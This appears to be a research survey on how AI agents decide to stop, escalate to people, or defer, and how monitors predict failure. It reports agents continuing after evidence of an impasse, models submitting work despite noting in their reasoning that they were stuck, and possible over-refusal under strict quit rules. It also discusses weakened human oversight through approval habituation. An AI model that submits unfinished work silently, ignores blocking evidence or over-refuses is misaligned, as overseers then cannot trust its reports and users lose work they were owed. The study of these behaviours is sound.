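An agent that keeps working despite an obstacle may have failed to detect it, or may have detected it and continued anyway. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) separated these explanations with ImpasseBench, a benchmark of 102 software repair tasks. The researchers introduced faults into the environment, such as a read-only source folder or a missing package, and recorded 19,371 runs by eight models. Six of the twelve types of fault need outside help. Others only prevent the agent from testing its work, or disappear when it retries, so an agent that gives up at the first error also does badly.

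For each fault, the researchers defined in advance what an agent must have seen to be sure it needs help. One error message is not enough. If a package is missing, for example, the agent must also have tried and failed to install it. A program then found the step in each run where the agent had seen enough evidence.

When the fault required outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to show it, typically within seven or eight steps, yet 33.5% continued until they had used their full budget of 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a text-parsing library whose source folder it could not change. By the fifth step, the system had blocked its edit, shown that another user owned the folder, and blocked its attempt to change the permissions. The agent kept trying until the budget ran out.

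In most of these runs, then, the agents failed to act on evidence they had. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of 95 failed runs by teams of agents also contained evidence that would have justified stopping, and that no agent used it. That finding is weaker because the runs were already known to have failed, and warning signs are easier to spot in hindsight. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their criteria beforehand.

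When the researchers gave agents a tool for escalating to a human and told them to use it for persistent faults they could not fix, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents also made a few premature handoffs, when the fault would have gone away. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited greatly, but Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool and hardly changed. For that model, the researchers added a monitor that recognised the pattern of evidence and prompted the agent to review its remaining work. After the researchers repaired the environment, the model's success rate on a separate set of tasks was 21.8% with the monitor and 7.6% without it.

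### An explicit option to quit

Agents can also have good reason to quit a task that is possible but dangerous. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky scenarios in which a language model simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The user's request was harmless but left out something important. In one example, a user wants to move all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

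The researchers compared three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

Merely permitting agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average and left helpfulness almost unchanged. In the Bitcoin illustration, the agent with this prompt notices the ambiguity but sends the money to the first address anyway. The detailed rules raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The averages hide large differences between models:

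| Model | Scenarios in which it quit under the detailed rules | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of the time and remained about as helpful. Quitting gave up little because most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, and the simulator deliberately created situations in which agents were likely to go wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues did not test the same rules on ordinary tasks, where an agent that must quit whenever it can't rule out harm might refuse a lot of useful work.

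### Predicting failure from a model's activations

When a task is feasible, an agent usually can't find conclusive evidence that its run will fail, so a monitor has to act on probabilities. In the BAGEN experiments, agents' declarations that a task was impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but most of the declarations came late. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect failure earlier with probes that read the agent's internal activations.

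Their method, a probe cascade, checks a run after each of its first six rounds of action and response. If the predicted risk of failure is above that round's threshold, the software stops the run. The main difficulty is setting the thresholds so that most of the runs that would succeed are allowed to finish. Ruan and colleagues call the share that finish "recall", so a 90% recall target means accepting the loss of up to 10% of successes. They set up the cascade as follows:

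1. Collect complete runs with known outcomes, and train a separate probe for each round to predict failure.
2. Give each round a minimum share of successful runs that it must let through, such as 98%. Using a separate set of runs, find the lowest threshold that meets this minimum with 95% confidence.
3. Repeat this for every combination of minimums. With six options for each of six rounds, there are 46,656 combinations.
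4. Simulate each combination on further runs, and discard those whose overall recall is less than two percentage points above the target.
5. Choose the remaining combination that saves the most tokens. If none remains, stop no runs at all.

The search is necessary because the losses at each round can add up. Suppose 100 runs would succeed and each of two checks lets 98 of them through. Then 98 survive if both checks would stop the same two runs, but only 96 if they would stop different ones. With six such checks, the number could be as low as 88. The researchers can't tell which case applies from the pass rate for each check, so they have to measure how many runs survive the whole sequence.

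They tested three small models on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and on the WebShop shopping tasks. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, compared with the best policy that checks each run only once:

| Environment and model | One check, 90% recall | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
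| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The cascade did better partly because the point at which failure becomes predictable varies across models and tasks. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it was 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third. The search can make the early checks lenient when the early signal is weak.

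Activations were more informative than simple behavioural features, such as token probabilities and error messages. At a 95% recall target for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a cascade that used only behavioural features saved 9.9% of tokens, while one that used activations saved 41.6%. Adding the behavioural features to the activations did not improve the result.

All of these models have 7 billion parameters or fewer. The savings are measured in generated tokens and exclude the computation needed to collect activations while an agent runs.

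### How many runs does a guarantee need?

Average recall stayed close to the target in every setting, but individual trials varied. In one set of tests on TextCraft, recall fell below the target in up to 4 of 20 splits of the data. An operator who needs a guarantee has to test the finished cascade on new runs.

The calculation is the same as for a limit on an agent's failure rate. A cascade that really lets through only 99% of successful runs has just under a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of letting through all 299 in a test. To be 95% confident that the cascade preserves at least 99% of successes, an operator therefore needs 299 successful runs, and the cascade must stop none of them. In general, the minimum number of runs, n, for a recall target ρ is

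n = ln 0.05 / ln ρ

rounded up, which gives 149 runs for a target of 98%. If the cascade wrongly stops even one run in the test, the minimum for 99% rises to 473. Failed runs don't count, so an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time would need about 1,500 attempts to produce 299 successes. A better probe would save more computation, but it wouldn't reduce this minimum.

The cascade also saves fewer tokens when few runs succeed. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, and the cascade saved 2% to 4% of tokens. Ruan and colleagues consider this the right way for the method to fail, because it avoids stopping runs that would have succeeded when there is little evidence to go on.

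### A monitor that reads only text

Commercial models don't usually expose their activations, so Liang, Ma and colleagues (*StopLoss*, 2026) trained a monitor that needs only the text of a run. They started with 4,867 finished coding tasks and cut each run into short windows, each containing the step number and the last three actions with their results. They labeled every window from a failed run "abort", windows from the last two steps of a successful run "deliver", and earlier windows from a successful run "continue".

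These labels are crude, because a failed run may have gone well for most of its length. But they require only the verifier's verdict, and with tens of thousands of windows a model can learn which patterns tend to precede failure. Liang and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and averaged the probabilities they assigned to "abort". The monitor checks a run every three steps, starting at step 5, and stops it as soon as the average reaches a threshold.

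They set the threshold using a set of successful runs. They took the highest score each run received at any check, and chose a threshold that at most 5% of these maximums exceeded. Using the maximum accounts for repeated checks, since one high score is enough to stop a run.

They then calculated what the monitor would have done in recorded runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 213 harder ones from SWE-bench Pro. For comparison, they had larger models read the same windows and estimate the probability of failure. Their main measure is the cost per retained solve:

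cost per retained solve = (cost of running the agent + cost of monitoring) / successful runs that the monitor did not stop

The table shows how this changed relative to finishing every run without a monitor. It includes the main version of StopLoss and the larger model that ranked failures best in each setting:

| Tasks and agent | Monitor | Cost per retained solve | Successes kept | Failures stopped |
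|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | +116.8% | 91.8% | 20.2% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | +34.7% | 95.7% | 32.3% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | +59.3% | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | −26.5% | 95.3% | 31.1% |

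StopLoss is a weak predictor, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.62 on windows from runs that had cost about the same so far. It saves money mainly because each check costs only about 0.025 cents.

The 4.5% saving on Verified also comes from very few runs. Liang and colleagues found eight correct stops in the full set of 499 runs in that setting, and three of these accounted for about two thirds of the money that correct stops saved. On Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the monitor never stopped a run, so it only added its own cost.

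The threshold did not carry over well to new tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, the monitor stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, although the researchers had used easier tasks to set the threshold for 5%. Successful runs on Pro are longer, so they go through more checks and have more chances to cross the threshold.

### When does stopping early pay?

Claude Opus 5 was the best judge of failure in the study, with an AUROC of 0.75 on Verified, and yet using it there raised the cost per solve by about a third. The reason becomes clear if we separate three effects. Let g be the share of the agent's running cost that early stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the full running cost, and r the share of successes that the monitor stops. The total cost is then multiplied by 1 − g + m, and the number of successes by 1 − r, so

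new cost per solve / old cost per solve = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

The ratio is below 1 only if

g > m + r

Stopping runs early lowers the cost per solve only if the savings outweigh the cost of the checks and the lost successes combined. On Verified, Opus 5 as the judge saved 16.0% of the running cost, but its checks added 44.9% and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solve was therefore (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) = 1.35 times the cost without the judge. To break even, the judge would have had to save 49.2% of the running cost. If its checks had been free, the cost per solve would have fallen by about 12%. On Pro, where the agent's runs cost much more relative to the checks, the same judge lowered the cost per solve by 26.5%.

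The formula also makes other results comparable. In its best case, the probe cascade saved 60.2% of tokens and lost about 10% of successes, so tokens per success fell by more than half, not counting the overhead of monitoring.

However, the break-even condition treats a lost success as worth only the average computing cost of producing one, and a working fix is usually worth far more. Finishing all 425 Verified runs with GPT-5.6 Luna cost $28.44 and produced 306 fixes. Liang and colleagues report that StopLoss lowered the cost per fix, but it saved only about $1.55 in total and lost three working fixes. The monitor was therefore worthwhile only if a fix was worth less than about 50 cents.

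The same reservation applies to the largest savings. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, total spending fell by about 45%, but 40 of the 144 successful runs were lost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Pro, StopLoss had a lower cost per solve than Opus 5, but Opus 5 kept four more successes, so an operator who valued the fixes highly would prefer Opus 5. A version of StopLoss built on Qwen3-8B lowered the cost per solve in the same setting by 48.1%, but kept only 83.2% of the successes.

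### Restarting a stopped run

Wrongly stopping a run does much less damage if the agent gets another chance. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) combined early stopping with a second attempt by the same model. Their monitor has only 0.6 billion parameters and reads the task and the last eight steps. They trained it on final outcomes and on how many of the target tests the agent's code would have passed at each step.

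They trained the monitor on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and applied it to four models on SWE-bench Verified. With a threshold set to stop 5% of successful runs, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 10.0% to 12.0%. The monitor also saved 16.0% on Gemini 3 Flash, even though that model's activations and token probabilities are not available.

For the restarts, they used a looser threshold to catch more failures, which also stopped about a quarter of successful runs, and they trained a separate monitor for each model. The new attempt starts without the old conversation, because summaries of a failed attempt tended to lock the agent into the same faulty reasoning. The old code edits are available but switched off at first, with a warning in the prompt that they may be right, incomplete or completely wrong. The agent can inspect, apply or ignore them.

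| Model | No monitor | Restart from scratch | Restart with old edits available | Extra tokens with old edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 36.9% |

Qwen3.6-27B did better after being stopped when the old edits were available. The monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch rescued 23 of the failures but lost 22 of the successes, a net gain of one. With the old edits available, the agent rescued 33 failures and lost 7 successes, a net gain of 26.

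Some of this benefit comes from letting the original run continue longer. After an alarm, the software waits for the agent to finish its current edits so that the new attempt doesn't inherit half-finished code. When the researchers stopped runs immediately, the agent failed on 18.8% of the wrongly stopped runs that would have succeeded, instead of 8.8%. The wait also helps explain why this method uses more tokens than restarting from scratch, which used only 18.2% extra tokens for Qwen3.6-27B.

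The improvement over no monitor was statistically significant for all three models. The advantage over restarting from scratch was significant for Qwen3.6-27B and for the three models combined, but not for either of the other two alone. Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent feedback from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, during the run. The success rate rose by 4.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.8 for Gemma4-31B but fell by 3.2 for Qwen3.6-27B, and none of these changes was significant. They did not compare restarting with making several complete attempts at a task and choosing the best patch, so there may be better uses for the extra tokens.

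Restarting also assumes that the task is feasible. If a source folder is read-only, a new attempt will run into the same barrier.

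## When should a system hand a task to a person?

A system should hand a task to a person when the person would do enough better to justify the time they spend on it. It therefore has to estimate the person's chance of success as well as its own. In published tests, language models differed widely in how readily they handed tasks to a person, and coding agents often guessed when they should have asked. The person's help may get worse as the number of requests grows.

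### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for declining a task. But someone usually has to take over a declined task, and that person can fail too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, therefore proposed learning to defer. The system learns both what to answer and when to pass a case on, and its training counts the errors of whoever makes the final decision. Their example is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and often misses the unpigmented kind. Passing doubtful cases to a doctor doesn't help if the doctor misses even more of them.

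Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss for each case as follows:

- if the system answers: 1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is right
- if it defers: 1 if the person is wrong, 0 if the person is right, plus a consultation cost c

If c is 0.05, twenty consultations cost as much as one error. To minimise the average loss, the system should defer when

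P(person is right) − c > P(system is right)

Suppose two kinds of case, A and B, are equally common. The system is right 70% of the time on A and 80% on B, while the person is right 60% of the time on A and 99% on B. A system that looked only at its own confidence would defer A, where it is less sure, and keep B. The final answers would be right 70% of the time, down from 75% for the system alone. Deferring B and keeping A raises accuracy to 84.5% and is worthwhile as long as c is below 0.19. The intervention advantage described earlier is the same comparison, made partway through an agent's run.

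Training a system on this loss directly is hard because the loss counts errors. A small change to the system usually leaves the count the same, so the loss gives little direction to training methods that work by small improvements. Researchers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with enough data and a flexible enough model, also leads to the best decisions under the original loss.

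Mozannar and Sontag built a consistent surrogate by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The system spreads its probability over the ordinary answers and "defer", and its loss is

−log P(correct answer) − log P(defer)

The second term counts only if the person was right, so training makes deferral more likely on cases that the person tends to get right. Let r be the person's chance of being right. At the minimum, the system gives each answer its true probability divided by 1 + r, and gives "defer" r / (1 + r). In case A, its best answer gets 0.7/1.6 = 44% and "defer" gets 0.6/1.6 = 38%, so it answers. In case B, the figures are 40% and 50%, so it defers. (This version leaves out the consultation cost.)

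A simpler method is to train one model to answer and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this gives the same decisions. A limited model may do worse because it is partly fitted to cases the person will handle anyway. In Mozannar and Sontag's example, a person is always right about the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. The model does badly on both groups when trained on everyone, but when trained together with the deferral rule, it learns to handle the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the person.

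This method assumes a record of answers from one person whose abilities don't change. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later surrogates for choosing among several experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method that handles missing expert answers and controls how much work each expert gets.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the available experts and their accuracy change over time. The system finds out only whether the answer it chose was right. If it stopped consulting an expert, it would never learn that the expert had improved, so it sometimes chooses at random. Under certain technical assumptions, its total excess loss over T decisions, compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The guaranteed limit on the average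 excess loss per decision therefore shrinks towards zero, but cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many decisions.

### How readily do language models escalate?

Most language models have had no such training with a particular person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured when eight of them chose to escalate. In the four main tasks, which used records of human decisions, the models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

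In each case, the model made a prediction and then decided whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The prompt included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The researchers varied this accuracy and recorded how often each model escalated. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

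By Chow's rule, if a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table compares each model's threshold with that figure. The last column gives the cost of an error, relative to escalating, for which the model's threshold would be right:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Distance from 75% | Relative cost of an error that would justify it |
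|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | −22 points | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | −19 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | +6 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | +10 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | +16 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | +17 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | over +25 | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | over +25 | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The prompts stated no costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the threshold by 38 points, perhaps without noticing. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The thresholds are rough summaries, since some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

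DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average belief of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but only because underestimates of up to 38 points (on loans) and overestimates of up to 27 points (on toxic comments) cancelled out.

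The researchers then tried telling two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, letting them reason more, or both. The table shows how often the models made the right choice for that cost:

| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| With costs | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| With more reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| With both | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Training worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint and compare the expected costs of acting and escalating. After training, the model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every task, including the film task, which was not in its training data.

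However, the hint had told the model how accurate it was likely to be. Without the hint, it was right roughly 84% of the time on the two tasks tested, and only 48% to 68% of the time when an error was penalized four times as heavily as escalating. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, so it did the arithmetic correctly with a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

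### Several agents, one person

So far, each question has carried a fixed penalty. When one person supervises several agents, a question from one agent can also delay answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the person a question, and withdraw it if a search finds the answer first. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

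Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If p is the initial chance that they do, and α is the chance that one search would then find it, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One tells it when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching while it waits for a reply. Continuing to search is worthwhile as long as

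q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's time to answer, w the cost of each period of delay, and a the chance that the person is available in a given period. The expression in brackets is what a successful search saves.

Suppose p = 0.6, α = 0.5, η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1. A successful search saves 3, so searching is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. That chance starts at 30% and falls to 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five, so the agent should stop searching after the fifth failure. The best time to ask depends on the burden of interrupting the person. If that burden is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three.

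An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because searching delays that work, while the person can answer as the agent continues. In one example from the paper, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, but the same agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately, even though the chance that it uses the person's time rises from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks few questions is therefore not always using the person's attention well.

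Which question a person should answer first depends on what other tasks are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance of finding its answer. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If task C is also waiting and only the person can resolve it, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find the answer, leaving the person free for C.

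Wang and colleagues propose a policy for agents that share one person. It estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and includes this delay in the cost of asking a question. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was only 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking, but only 1% lower than that of a similar policy that ignored the delay to other agents. With 48 tasks, the advantage over the similar policy grew to 12%, so coordinating questions matters most when many agents share one person. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that agents never proceed on a guess.

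### When do deployed agents ask?

In real use, at least one coding agent asks more questions as tasks get harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

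Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify vague requests (13%), request missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). The agent might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking.

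Claude asks more questions on hard tasks, which suggests some awareness of its uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study also relied on Claude to classify its data, and the researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons.

### Requests with missing information

Controlled tests can show whether an agent asks the right questions, because the researchers know what information is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 coding and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each, using missing, ambiguous or contradictory instructions. In one task, the agent had to find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question targeted one of the gaps.

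The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts:

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that targeted a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
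| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Coding, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Coding, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The GPT models usually went ahead without asking about the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about more of them on database tasks, but nearly three quarters of its questions on coding tasks did not address the gaps. Success rates were low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task.

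Asking everything before starting would not have solved the problem, because most gaps in the database tasks became apparent only when the model inspected the database. When Opus 4.6 could read only the task description, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Noticing a gap wasn't always enough either. In 45% of the Claude failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

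Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it earned a further reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more of the new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

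An agent can still fail after it gets the information it needs. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, reveals the rest gradually and criticises the agent's work. The strongest models succeeded about half as often under these conditions as when they were given the same tasks in full. Missing information was rarely the only cause of failure, because the agents also introduced bugs and forgot earlier requirements. *SWE-Clar* (2026) scores an agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the software it builds, which makes these problems easier to tell apart.

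Some missing details matter more than others. *RealSWE* (2026) recommends that users state the desired behaviour when they report a bug and the motivation when they request a new feature. If they don't, the agent could ask about that one point before it starts.

### When people approve by habit

The case for deferring also weakens if people stop paying attention. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents on GitHub in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

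Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely reason that reviewers approved more of the agents' code and commented on it less. Better code could have had the same effect, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. Reviewers may still have learned to give agents more suitable tasks, so the study doesn't show that reviewers missed more faults.

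Developers who review code carefully can be less careful about approving an agent's actions, such as running a command that deletes data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

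Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and warns that people stop paying close attention over time. A high approval rate could also mean that most of the actions are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

Even an attentive person may not know what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt did not make the effects clear in 31. For example, a request to run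 a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

In learning to defer, fatigue can change which cases the system should hand over. Suppose the person who is right 99% of the time on case B falls to 75% after many requests. The system, which is right 80% of the time, should then keep the case. Each request also makes the person slightly more likely to make errors on later tasks, and the decision to hand over a case should account for those errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats attention as a limited resource that each request partly uses up, although its results come from a model and not from a study of people.

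One remedy is to interrupt people less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a system, now standard on several plans, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar mode, says that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly practise the work without AI, and choosing ones with the expertise to judge the results.

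People can also supervise an agent without approving every step. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching for problems, but the study did not measure whether they caught more of them.

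## How do robots detect that they have succeeded or failed?

Robots detect success and failure mainly in two ways. A model that processes images and text can judge a recording of the attempt, or a small program can monitor the model that controls the robot for signs of failure. Both methods catch many failures, but their accuracy varies a lot between tasks, and detectors trained on some tasks work less well on others.

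A coding agent's verifier can run a test, but a robot has to work out from cameras and other sensors whether a peg is fully in its hole. A robot also can't undo some failures, such as breaking a glass, so the timing of a failure alarm matters as much as its accuracy. Judging a finished attempt helps the robot decide whether to try again. Detecting a failure under way, such as a slipping grip, can limit the damage. Predicting a failure before anything visible goes wrong would be the most useful, but it is also the hardest.

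### Judging a finished attempt

Robotics researchers often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge whether a robot's attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. It scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

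| Model | Type | Average over sources | Assembly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 77% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | General | 69% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 69% | 49% |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 63% | 53% |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 62% | 50% |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 51% | 50% |

None of the five specialised failure detectors beat the general model it was built from. In one set of videos, RoboFAC-7B labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported 81% accuracy, but about 80% of their test cases were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well.

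The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on physical contact, as in the assembly tasks. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer "success". In one video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame, but Gemma-4-31B answered that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. Its wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so the errors don't seem to come from too little reasoning.

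Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Navasardyan and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Better vision may not be enough for the assembly tasks, since a camera can't always show whether two parts touch. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, but none of the models used this data.

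### Estimating progress from video

A judgment made at the end comes too late to correct the current attempt, so researchers also estimate progress during the task. Generative Value Learning shuffles the frames of a video and has a vision-language model estimate how complete the task is in each one. Shuffling makes the model rely on what the frames show, because if they were in order it could simply raise its estimate each time. The researchers then put the estimates back in chronological order and check whether they rise.

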